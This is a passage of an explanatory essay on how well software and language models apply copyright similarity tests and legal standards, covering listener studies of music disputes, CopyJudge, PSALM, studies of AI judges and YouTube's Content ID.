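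Fifty-one listeners took part, nearly all of them native speakers of Chinese. Of these, 28 heard the disputed parts of the original recordings. The other 23 heard the melodies alone, played on a computer piano, and read the lyrics as text. Everyone got instructions based on those given to US juries, rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5, and said whether the second work infringed.

The researchers also ran two programs. The first computes "percent melodic identity". It moves both melodies into the same key, gives every note the same length, aligns the notes with a method borrowed from genetics, and counts the matches. If melodies of 20 and 30 notes have 15 matching notes, the score is 15 divided by the average length of 25, or 60 percent. Learned Hand compared tunes in a similar way. The second program, Musly, compares timbre and rhythm but not melody.

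Yuan and several of the same colleagues had run a pilot in 2020 with 20 listeners and 17 disputes, all about melody.

| Who or what judged | Agreement in the pilot (17 disputes) | Agreement in the main study (40 disputes) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual listeners, full recording | 58% | 57.9% |
| Individual listeners, melody only | 54% | 57.5% |
| Individual readers, lyrics only | 49% | 51.5% |
| Melody program | 71% | 75% |
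| Musly | 71% | 68% |
| Average rating of all listeners, full recording | – | 83% |

Individual listeners did barely better than answering "no infringement" every time, which would have matched 55 percent of the 40 outcomes. The disputed pairs were hard, as one would expect if obvious disputes rarely reach a verdict. The listeners weren't simply bad at hearing resemblance, since in the pilot they were almost always right about pairs of songs that the researchers had matched at random.

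The table unfairly favors the programs over individual people, because Yuan and colleagues picked the cutoff for the programs' numerical scores after seeing the 40 outcomes. When they treated the listeners' average ratings the same way, agreement with the outcomes rose to 83 percent, three more disputes than for the melody program.

Choosing the cutoff after seeing the outcomes can also make a useless program look good. If a program scored each pair at random and someone then picked the cutoff that best matched these 40 outcomes, it would agree with about 60 percent of them on average. About one time in ten, it would agree with at least 27, which was Musly's result. Musly's scores also had almost no correlation with the listeners' ratings of the same recordings (0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). The melody program's 30 out of 40 is much harder to attribute to luck, since random scores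 would do that well less than one time in a hundred, but a new set of disputes would be a better test.

People chose the level of abstraction at two points. The designers of the melody program decided to compare pitches and ignore rhythm, harmony and instruments. Yuan and colleagues then chose the excerpts, which averaged 25 seconds. In some cases the parties had argued about something vague, such as the "groove", over a long stretch, and also about a specific melody or lyric in a shorter one. The researchers then used only the shorter one.

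The choice of level made a visible difference in two famous disputes. A judge held that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". The melody program matched more than half the notes, but people who heard the full recordings rated the songs below 2 out of 5 for similarity. In the "Blurred Lines" case, a jury found that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams had infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", but the phrases that Gaye's side relied on most had only 45 percent of their notes in common, which two random melodies from the same scales could easily match.

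The test hardly covered filtration, because Yuan and colleagues left out disputes about whether the shared material could be protected at all, such as those where both songs resembled works in the public domain. In these disputes the songs are similar but the defendant should still win, so they are the cases that would distinguish a program that can filter out unprotected material from one that only measures resemblance.

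In one dispute, a drummer's track and a commercial for the drug Celebrex had nearly identical drum patterns. The judge dismissed the suit because the patterns were so common that the commercial's composer could have arrived at them independently. Neither piece had a melody, so a program that counts matching notes would also clear the commercial, but without checking whether the rhythm was common.

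Some of the other labels don't depend on similarity. In Selle v. Gibb, over the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love", and Repp v. Webber, over *The Phantom of the Opera*, the melodies were remarkably similar, but the defendants won because they convinced the courts that they were very unlikely to have known the earlier songs. A program that judged only similarity would get both cases wrong, even if it judged similarity perfectly.

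An older program did include something like filtration. According to Yuan and colleagues, Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009) weighted melodic patterns against a database of 14,063 pop songs, so that common patterns counted for less. Their best version matched 18 of 20 decisions, while percent melodic identity matched 16. The idea is promising, but rarity is only a rough guide to whether a phrase is protected. A phrase that is rare in pop can still come from an old folk tune, and a composer's original hook can become common because other people copied it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* places filtration at the time of the alleged infringement, so the database would also need to exclude songs released after that date.

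### *Altai* in a set of prompts

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI-generated image with a copyrighted one. It uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to apply the three steps of *Altai*, including filtration. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now old.

For abstraction, the model is prompted to break both images down into components such as composition, themes, colors and textures. For filtration, it is prompted to identify which components copyright probably doesn't protect and list the rest. The filtration prompt includes generic concepts, common patterns, functional features and public-domain material as examples of what to remove. For comparison, three copies of the model each score the similarity of the two images from 0 to 1 and give reasons. Each copy then receives the others' answers and may revise its own, for up to five rounds,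 before a final model combines the scores. The scoring models also receive examples rated by people, three for each point on a scale from 0 to 5.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two datasets. The first, D-Rep, is an existing set of pairs of real and generated images that people had rated from 0 to 5 for similarity. They used 4,000 pairs and counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement. They made the second dataset themselves from ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. They had three image generators draw each character and artwork, then picked one infringing and one non-infringing image of each from every generator, which gave 120 images.

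| Method | Accuracy on D-Rep | Accuracy on cartoons | Accuracy on artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between pixels | 27.4% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| SSCD, a copy detector | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
| PDF-Emb, trained on 36,000 D-Rep pairs | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

CopyJudge judged 55 of the 60 cartoon images correctly, while the next-best method got 37. On the artworks, CopyJudge beat SSCD by only two images. PDF-Emb did worse on the cartoons than on D-Rep, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to one dataset, a problem CopyJudge avoided.

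The D-Rep result is less impressive. CopyJudge was right 75.7 percent of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 73 percent of the time, because about 27 percent of the pairs counted as infringing. That share is estimated from the scores of the weakest methods, which flagged almost everything when Liu and colleagues set each method's threshold to get the best F1 score. F1 balances the share of infringing pairs a method catches against the share of its flags that are right. Given its F1 score of 51, CopyJudge caught a little under half of the infringing pairs, and a little over half of its flags were right.

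Members of the public in effect chose the level of abstraction for D-Rep's labels by deciding what made two images look alike. Liu and colleagues chose it for the other 120 images when they picked which ones infringed. No court or lawyer supplied labels for either set.

They also measured what each part of the system contributes, using 200 D-Rep pairs and five runs. The model alone had an accuracy of 73.7 percent and an F1 score of 42.4. Adding abstraction and filtration, the steps taken from the legal procedure, raised these to 76.5 percent and 44.8. Adding only a few examples that people had rated for similarity gave the same accuracy and a higher F1 score of 48.4.

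D-Rep's similarity ratings can't show whether the filtration was correct, and testing against them may penalize correct filtration. Suppose two images share only a sunset over the sea. People asked about similarity will probably rate them highly. A good filter removes the sunset, because anybody may paint one, so the system gives the pair a low score, which counts as a mistake in the test. A newer model would probably agree with D-Rep's raters more often, but that wouldn't make it better at deciding what an artist owns.

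### Ten questionnaires for a pair of texts

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes PSALM, an LLM judge for text that is based on EU copyright law. It has ten evaluators, each with its own set of questions. Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scene sequence and the fictional world. Three measure how well the newer text fits an exception for parody, pastiche or quotation. The last measures how much of the material is stock.

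The plot evaluator, for example, prompts the model to compare the sequence of events and their causes, the overall structure, the conflicts, the turning points, the handling of time, and how the threads come together. The model grades each on a five-step scale from "clearly different" to "identical or near-identical", then weighs the grades and chooses an overall score of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

Scharrenberg and Sun set the weights themselves, after reading court decisions and narrative theory. They gave the most weight to specific chains of events and the least to generic plot functions. For "Forty Grams", that puts most of the weight on the scenes and very little on the outline. The weights make PSALM's choice of level of abstraction unusually visible, and a lawyer who disagrees can change them. But fixed weights let a high score on one question make up for a low score on another, and Scharrenberg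 and Sun concede that in law one missing element can defeat a claim.

PSALM was validated on five pairs of texts written for each evaluator, one pair for each step on its scale. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model judged each pair five times. About 95 percent of the scores fell within 0.1 of the intended value, and the average error was 0.037. The worst errors all came from the evaluators for characters and pastiche.

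This shows that the model follows the questionnaires consistently, but not that the questionnaires are right, because the same two people wrote the questions, the test pairs and the expected answers. Scharrenberg and Sun make this distinction themselves and call for a test against expert judgments. They also consider PSALM more reliable when similarity is very high or very low than in borderline cases.

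They then used PSALM to study a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. After they trained it on about 500 passages of Dutch literature from before 1900, in modern translation, its average scores for style and content rose from 0.30 or less to 0.95 or more. We can learn little about non-literal copying from this, because the trained model mostly reproduced the passages word for word, and a verbatim copy is similar to the original at every level.

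In a second, more informative experiment, Scharrenberg and Sun trained the model to unlearn some of the works. Exact matches with those works disappeared, and the scores for style and content fell to between about 0.15 and 0.35. Before any of this training, the average scores for the same works had been between 0.04 and 0.21, so a little resemblance apparently survived the loss of the exact wording.

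An earlier system, Chun's AIStorySimilarity (2024), compares stories by plot, character and theme but does not assess whether the law protects what they share. Scharrenberg and Sun report that its scores correlated with human annotations at 0.72 to 0.85, which is good agreement about how similar two stories are. For the pharmacist film, however, a high plot score would be accurate but would not show whether the law protects the shared plot.

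### Is style free to copy?

PSALM counts similar writing style as a sign of infringement, and many lawyers would object. Suppose someone uses the short sentences and dry tone of "Forty Grams" in a story about a lighthouse keeper who is going deaf. The two stories share no sentence, scene, outline or theme, so none of the four levels covers what the second writer took. PSALM's style evaluator doesn't consider subject matter and would probably give the pair a high score. If copyright doesn't protect style, the evaluator flags something that every writer is entitled to do.

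The usual slogan is that you can't copyright style. In *Elements of Style*, Sobel (2024) cites a law review article by Alhadeff, Cuene and Del Real that treats style as an idea rather than expression, and two US rulings that refused to protect a style. In 2020, a court rejected a plaintiff's claim to own the anime art style. In 2001, another court held that Yankee Candle had no copyright in its style of label photograph, which ran to the edge of the label without a border.

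Sobel nevertheless argues that the slogan that copyright doesn't protect style misdescribes US law. "Style" can mean a whole genre, such as anime, but it can also mean a particular combination of choices, and courts sometimes protect a combination of elements that aren't protected individually. His main example is the illustrator Hollie Mengert. In 2022, a stranger adapted an image generator by training it on 32 of her illustrations, and it produced new pictures with different compositions and the same overall look. Sobel thinks this kind of similarity may count as infringement under an evenhanded reading of the law. He says he is describing the law, not defending it.

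Even if Sobel is right, his argument gives little support to PSALM's style score. He writes about pictures and US law, and his argument concerns a specific combination of choices. PSALM gives 40 to 50 percent of the weight for writing style to vocabulary and sentence structure. Scharrenberg and Sun justify this partly with research on identifying authors, which has found that such features distinguish writers. But a feature can identify an author without belonging to that author. Sentence length is useful for identification because it stays much the same in everything a person writes, so a copyright in it would cover books the author hasn't written yet.

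PSALM reports each dimension separately, so an operator who believes that style is free to copy can ignore the style score. PSALM also has a pastiche evaluator meant to recognize lawful imitation, but it was one of the two least reliable evaluators in validation.

These mistakes matter when a company uses the scores to block text. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that efforts to keep a model's output from resembling its sources can restrict more than the law intends. They propose that courts also look at how developers trained a model and whether particular decisions made it memorize more. This avoids comparing individual outputs but still requires filtration. As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, only memorized expression matters for copyright, and their measures also count memorized facts.

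### Benchmarks of non-literal copying

Other researchers have built tests of how often language models copy without repeating the exact words. Such a test needs an automatic way to recognize the copying, so its designers must first choose a level of abstraction.

*CopyBench* (2024) prompts language models to write an original story and checks whether the result shares events and characters with well-known copyrighted fiction. It was, as far as its authors knew, the first to measure this kind of copying. The paper chose events and characters because of earlier legal scholarship on literary works, and it notes that a story's originality depends heavily on context. This level of abstraction suits novels but not news articles, whose events are facts that anyone may repeat.

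A newer benchmark, *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025), puts copyrighted material into the prompt, with or without a copyright notice, and asks 12 vision-language models to extract, repeat, paraphrase or translate it. The answers are scored with automatic measures of text similarity, including one that compares meaning across languages. A higher score counts as a greater risk of infringement. These measures can detect a translation that a word-by-word comparison would miss, but they would also give a high score to a faithful translation of a list of facts that copyright doesn't protect.

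### Verdicts, ratings and filtration

These studies measure three different things: whether a program agrees with verdicts, whether it agrees with lay people's ratings of similarity, and whether it correctly separates protected material from the rest.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of works. In 40 pairs the second work takes a lot of protected expression from the first, in another 40 the works have little in common, and in the last 20 they are very similar but share only stock material. A program that measures overall similarity perfectly but can't filter out stock material will flag 60 pairs. It will match lay ratings of overall similarity on all 100 pairs. If the courts filter correctly, it will match 80 percent of their verdicts. If the test leaves out the 20 stock pairs, as Yuan and colleagues' test largely did, the program will match every verdict.

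| System | Agreement with verdicts | Agreement with lay ratings | Filtration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffler and colleagues' formula | Six disputes, argued on paper | Not tested | Left to the court |
| Melody program | 30 of 40 disputes | Correlation of 0.77 with ratings of the melodies | Not part of the program, and nearly absent from the test |
| CopyJudge | Not tested | 75.7% on D-Rep | Done by a model, with no expert labels to check it |
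| PSALM | Not tested | Not tested | A separate score for stock material, checked on five pairs |

PSALM comes closest to testing filtration, but it gives each pair of texts an overall score for stock material rather than removing that material from the comparison of plots or characters. In the Llama experiments, that score stayed near the middle of the scale whether the model was copying passages word for word or had never trained on them.

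A proper test would need pairs like the 20 in the example, such as two songs based on the same folk tune and two songs that are just as similar because one composer copied the other's invention. A program that only measures resemblance would treat both pairs alike. Specialists could also list the protected elements of each work without seeing the program's list, and researchers could compare the two lists item by item. Each work would need several specialists, because they would sometimes disagree, as the judges did about the Lotus menus.

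## Do language models apply standards as reliably as rules?

Recent language models apply standards about as consistently as rules, but it's much less clear that they apply standards as accurately. In the best-known comparison, GPT-5 made no errors with either kind of norm in a mock lawsuit that federal judges had decided far less predictably. However, the researchers had fixed in advance which answer the standard required, so a judge who used the discretion a standard allows could have been marked wrong on the law.

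### What cheap judgment does to the choice

A rule usually takes more work to write, and a standard takes more work to apply. The drafter of a rule has to investigate the possible cases in advance. A standard leaves that work to judges, and to people who want to know beforehand whether they may do something, one case at a time. In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor and economist Louis Kaplow concluded from this difference that the choice should depend heavily on how often the norm comes up, since one investigation can serve a million cases but is mostly wasted on a situation that arises twice.

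Suppose a rule costs $1,000,000 to draft and $100 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $100,000 to draft and $1,000 to apply. The rule costs $900,000 more to draft but saves $900 per case, so it pays for itself after 1,000 cases. If a language model cuts the cost of applying the rule to $1.00 and the standard to $1.10, the rule saves only ten cents per case and needs nine million cases to pay for itself. By Kaplow's reasoning, cheap machine judgment should lead to more standards, provided the machine applies them well enough.

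Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett went further in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2016). They argued that once prediction is easy, lawmakers won't have to choose between rules and standards. A legislature would state a goal, a program would predict which conduct best serves it in each situation, and people would receive a specific instruction, or "microdirective". A driver required to keep to a "reasonable speed" might see "38 miles per hour" on the dashboard, calculated for the street and the weather. The driver gets the certainty of a rule, and the law still adapts to circumstances as a standard does. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* similarly forecasts "computable standards and dynamic rules".

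A program needs an outcome to predict. For speed limits, it can predict accidents and journey times. For the film about the pharmacist's son, which shares only a plot outline with "Forty Grams", there is no such outcome to measure. The program could predict how a court would rule, but then courts would still be deciding what the norm requires. The predictions would also get harder to check as people obeyed them and fewer disputes reached court.

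Eric Alston and William Lehr make a broader version of this reply, arguing that computation can't replace judgment where people dispute the values behind a norm (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). Such disputes arise when new technology produces facts nobody anticipated, and also when everyone agrees on the facts but the standard doesn't determine which side of the line they fall on. The pharmacist film is an example of the second kind.

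None of this undermines Casey and Niblett's proposal for speed limits. Nor does it show that people do better, since a judge who watches the pharmacist film has no more basis for a decision than a program does. But a program that decides such a case chooses an answer rather than predicting one, so its choices should be compared with those of the people who decide such cases now.

### Which state's law?

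*Silicon Formalism* (Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, 2026) compared how language models apply rules and standards. It reused an experiment from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to decide a realistic but fictitious suit over a car accident.

In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, judges had to decide which state's law applied to an accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The experiment placed some judges in a Wyoming court, which follows a rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. It placed the others in South Dakota, which follows a standard that favors the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

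They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. Sympathy had no detectable effect. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, they add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the accident state, as the older rule would have required.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time under both the rule and the standard. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

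The result for the standard depends on what counted as correct. Posner and Saran kept Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error as any departure from the law, and in South Dakota that made the law of the parties' shared home state the right answer. That answer is common when two people from one state collide in another. But South Dakota's test presumes that the law of the place of injury applies, then lets the judge weigh several connections against that presumption. A judge who applied the accident state's law wasn't obviously departing from the law. Posner and Saran acknowledge that judges who departed from the expected answer may have been "exercising the discretion the standard affords".

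The experiment therefore scored the standard as if it were a second rule, "use the law of the shared home state". GPT-5's perfect score shows that it always gave the answer most lawyers would expect. The score doesn't measure how well GPT-5 would apply a standard that has no expected answer.

### Mistakes or discretion?

Posner and Saran had faced the same ambiguity a year earlier in *Judge AI* (2025), where they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. Spamann and Kloehn had run the original version with 32 federal judges in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016). The materials varied in whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent and in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic.

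The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, as with the law students in the original experiment. The professional judges did the opposite, and no change to the prompt made GPT-4o's decisions match theirs.

In a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran wrote that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. They preferred this reading to the view that the judges were wrong to consider a war criminal's personal qualities, which have no bearing on the legal question. They added that GPT-4o decided much as students did, and that few people think students judge better than professionals.

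The argument about students is weaker than it sounds, because professionals may be better judges overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. A better defense of the professionals is that Spamann and Kloehn deliberately made the precedent weak, and a judge may reasonably give such a precedent little weight.

Discretion can't fully explain the judges' decisions in the car-accident experiment. Wyoming's rule leaves no room for discretion, yet Klerman and Spamann found the judges less predictable under it than they had expected. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, some judges got facts or law wrong. The South Dakota judges who chose the accident state may have been weighing the connections or falling back on a rule they remembered from law school, and either would produce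 the same vote. With 61 judges spread over eight versions of the case, the experiment was also unlikely to detect any but large effects.

An operator who wants a model to use discretion may have trouble getting it to do so. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Prompts that raised the parties' sympathetic qualities, or that asked the models to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. All three models are old now, and newer ones may balance law and justice better.

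### A parrot in a restaurant

Models look much less rigid in another experiment, which comes closest to testing levels of abstraction. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested whether models weigh a rule's purpose as well as its text. In one of their stories, a restaurant bans dogs to stop pets from disturbing customers.

| Who comes in | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
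|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with her noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh, with a friend | No | No |

Louis and Paula are the hard cases because the ban's exact words cover only Louis, while a more general reading, as a ban on disruptive pets, covers only Paula.

Nunes and colleagues wrote four such rules, each in an older published version and a new one that no model could have seen in training. They asked 115 people, and 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2, to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person broke the rule. The rule's text and its purpose both affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. On the published versions, breaking the text raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points, and defeating the purpose raised them by 1.7 to 2.6. Newer and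 cheaper models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed the same pattern. Their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 or higher, depending on the model and the prompt, with a median of 0.91.

So models don't read every rule literally. The formalism that Posner and Saran found may come more from the setting, since a prompt about a judge in a courtroom probably pushes a model toward the law as written. This explanation fits Katz and Zamir's finding that the instructions largely determine whether a model follows law or justice.

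Models' judgments can correlate highly with people's even when the two disagree about hard cases, because people and models easily agree about easy ones such as Vicky's and Josh's. In a follow-up with yes-or-no answers, Claude 3 Opus classified cases that broke only the rule's text as violations 89 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the instructions, compared with 54 to 70 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For cases that defeated only the rule's purpose, the rates were 18 to 24 percent for Claude and 46 to 49 percent for Gemini. Choosing between these two models to enforce the dog ban would therefore also affect how literally the ban was applied.

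### How much notice is reasonable?

"Reasonable" is the most common standard in law, and it rarely has a single right answer. Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel put the same questions to 500 people and 26 models from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI for *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that the 25 scenarios included how much notice a landlord should give before entering a rental unit and how long a construction project may run late.

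The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, but they were more uniform, and in some cases the models seemed to treat reasonableness as a fixed rule. Suppose people's answers about the landlord run from 12 hours to three days, and a model answers "24 hours" every time. A sensible person might give that answer, but the model has in effect replaced the standard with a 24-hour rule, so some tenants who could have won before a jury would always lose under the model.

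The models also gave governments and companies more leeway than people did, and their answers were closest to those of older, white, male and college-educated respondents. Uniformity makes such a bias worse, because a model that never varies applies it to every case it handles, whereas a biased juror affects one trial.

But the models may have learned more than typical answers. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) ran three experiments with more than 10,000 simulated judgments, changing one fact at a time. When deciding whether someone had been careless, some models gave more weight to whether a precaution was customary than to whether it was worth its cost. Ordinary people do the same, though textbooks teach the economic test. The models generally responded to the same facts as people but often weighted them differently. That difference is serious for a standard that consists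 of weighing facts, and it will show up mainly in close cases.

### Rigid and ungrounded judgments

Besides being too rigid, a judge can misapply a standard by deciding on grounds that neither the law nor the evidence supports. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for these two failures separately. It uses 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. For each case, law professors and practicing lawyers wrote out three judgments: the court's own, one that applies the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that argues from the story on unsupported legal grounds.

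A model receives the evidence, the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, and must produce a charge, an outcome and a sentence. The test then measures which of the three written judgments is closest to the model's outcome and sentence. These are the results for Tu and colleagues' 128 evaluation cases, converted from percentages to counts.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
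|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that commercial models fail by being rigid and models with downloadable weights fail by being ungrounded. They are right about the misses, since 39 of the commercial models' 53 misses were rigid. But this doesn't show that better models are more rigid, because GPT-5.6 gave the fewest ungrounded judgments and tied for the fewest rigid ones. Gemini's split of seven to five could easily be chance.

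Whether a model's errors are ungrounded or rigid also depends on how an operator sets it up. When a system let the same Qwen model search legal materials in several steps, the model came closest to the court in 103 cases. Its ungrounded judgments fell from 39 to 2, while its rigid ones rose from 19 to 23.

The commercial models' results are impressive, and they weaken the claim that formalism makes a model unlike a real judge. But they are limited as evidence about standards. The test compares outcomes without assessing the model's arguments for them. It also treats the court's decision as correct, although another court might have decided differently. And because the cases are real and public, some may have been in a model's training data, even though Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names and hid the outcomes.

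### Does the answer change with the wording?

Critics object that a model's ruling may depend on how someone happens to phrase the question. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, re-examined 2024 experiments in which a judge, a lawyer and several scholars used chatbots to interpret contracts and statutes or to write whole opinions. They found that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt often changed the output enough to alter the outcome of the case. They compare the method to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

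Newer models are more consistent, at least in their overall pattern. Nunes and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 with four system prompts, and also reversed the rating scale so that 1 meant "strongly agree". Text and purpose affected the ratings in every version, which would not have happened if the models had simply favored the number 7.

But the same study also contains evidence for the critics. The wording did change how much text and purpose counted. Nunes and colleagues also added a reminder to some prompts that the model had only four seconds to answer, and to others that it had to reflect for fifteen. Such reminders affect people because people given four seconds really do have less time. A model that outputs a single number does the same amount of computing in both cases, so the reminders should not affect its answers. They did not affect GPT-4o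 or Llama 3.2, but with the four-second reminder, Gemini 1.5 Pro counted 54 percent of text-only cases as violations instead of 70 percent. The reminders also affected all four newer models, in ways that varied with the system prompt.

The comparison between the old and new stories supports the same conclusion. Nunes and colleagues designed the two sets to be equivalent, but breaking the rule's text affected ratings less in the new set. Among people, the effect shrank slightly, from 3.08 points to 2.78. The models shifted in the same direction, which Nunes and colleagues take as a sign that they share people's grasp of rules. But the models shifted more, and purpose also had more influence on their ratings in the new set. A critic could fairly say the models were too sensitive to details that were supposed to be irrelevant.

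Both sides can be right, because a change in the prompt's wording matters only for cases near the threshold. Suppose a model flags anything it rates above 4, and a new prompt raises every rating by 0.4. A case first rated 1.5 is still treated as lawful and one rated 6.5 is still treated as a violation, but one rated 3.8 becomes a violation. The correlation with people's ratings stays the same. An operator with mostly obvious cases could ignore the problem, but someone whose case was reclassified would have good reason to complain.

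There is less evidence about the models of mid-2026. Nunes and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two smaller models, but varied only how much the models reasoned before answering. Most gave much the same answers at every setting. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight as it reasoned more, with the text's effect falling from 0.79 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 would mean that the text decided everything. The study didn't vary the wording of the cases, so it doesn't show how these models would respond to rewording.

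Switching models can change the answer far more than rewording a prompt. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five frontier systems on whether a client should break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper than performing it. On identical cases, the share of answers recommending breach differed by up to 96 percentage points between systems. Lawyers have argued for over a century about whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to pay, so neither answer is plainly wrong. Two systems could each be consistent and still give a client opposite advice.

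### When nobody has written down the purpose

In all of these experiments, someone had already decided how to describe the conduct. The judges in the car-accident case knew where the accident happened and where the parties lived, and nobody disputed what counted as the accident. *JusticeAxis* supplies precedents that lawyers had selected as comparable, and selecting them means deciding which features of a case matter. Copyright systems such as CopyJudge have to choose the description themselves, but there are no expert labels to check their choices against.

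The restaurant story comes close to testing this, but it states the ban's purpose. Otherwise, a model would have to infer why the owner banned dogs. If the aim was to keep out noisy dogs, Paula's parrot may stay. If it was to stop pets from disturbing customers, the parrot has to leave. If it was to keep the room quiet, the same reasoning also applies to a crying baby and a man shouting into his phone. Nunes and colleagues wrote the middle purpose into the story, so their results show how well models weigh a stated purpose against a text, but not which purpose a model would have picked.

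## What happened when automatic filters enforced copyright?

Automatic filters took over most copyright enforcement on the largest platforms, mainly by avoiding the question courts find hardest, which is whether a new work takes someone's expression in another form. The filters only search for pieces of particular recordings, images and texts. They do this well, but they still make many mistakes about what the law allows, because they flag some lawful material that contains a match and miss infringing works that don't.

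### How Content ID works

YouTube launched its filter, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over its users' uploads. Record labels, film studios and other approved copyright owners supply copies of their works. Content ID scans each new video for matches to these copies, according to YouTube's *How Content ID works*.

Content ID compares fingerprints, which are compact summaries of how audio sounds or video looks. A good fingerprint changes little when someone compresses the file or adds background noise. According to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), Content ID checks music by first looking for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, which lets it catch cover versions. Google engineers tested a similar method in 2007, and their results imply that it recognizes about 99.7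 percent of full tracks and about 90 percent of degraded or ten-second clips.

A match produces a claim, and YouTube then applies the action the copyright owner chose in advance. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, the owner can choose to block the video, run ads on it for the owner's benefit, or only track its views, and the choice can vary by country. Owners nearly always choose ads. Yet most debate about such filters has concentrated on blocking, as Grosse Ruse-Khan points out in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*.

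None of these steps involves judging expression. Suppose the publisher of "Forty Grams" registers the audiobook. Content ID should catch anyone who uploads a chapter of it. It would probably miss a fan who reads the same chapter aloud, because the fan has made a new recording and speech has no melody to compare. The fan has still copied every sentence, so for spoken text the filter works at a lower level of abstraction than the first row of the table. It would also flag a critic who plays a minute of the audiobook to complain about the narrator, a use the law may well permit.

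### Why few people dispute a claim

In 2025, the latest year covered by YouTube's figures, Content ID accounted for 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on the site, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Owners with access | 7,626 |
| Owners who used it | 4,454 |
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
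| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67.42% |
| Claims that only a lawsuit could keep alive | 10,698 |

The published numbers aren't enough to work out how many claims were wrong, because uploaders may have left some wrong claims undisputed. Multiplying the two percentages gives about one wrong claim in 290, but this treats every undisputed claim as correct. Suppose uploaders never dispute a correct claim. If they dispute every wrong one, 12.8 million disputes mean an error rate of half a percent. If they dispute only one wrong claim in a hundred, the same number of disputes means nearly 1.3 billion wrong claims, about half the total.

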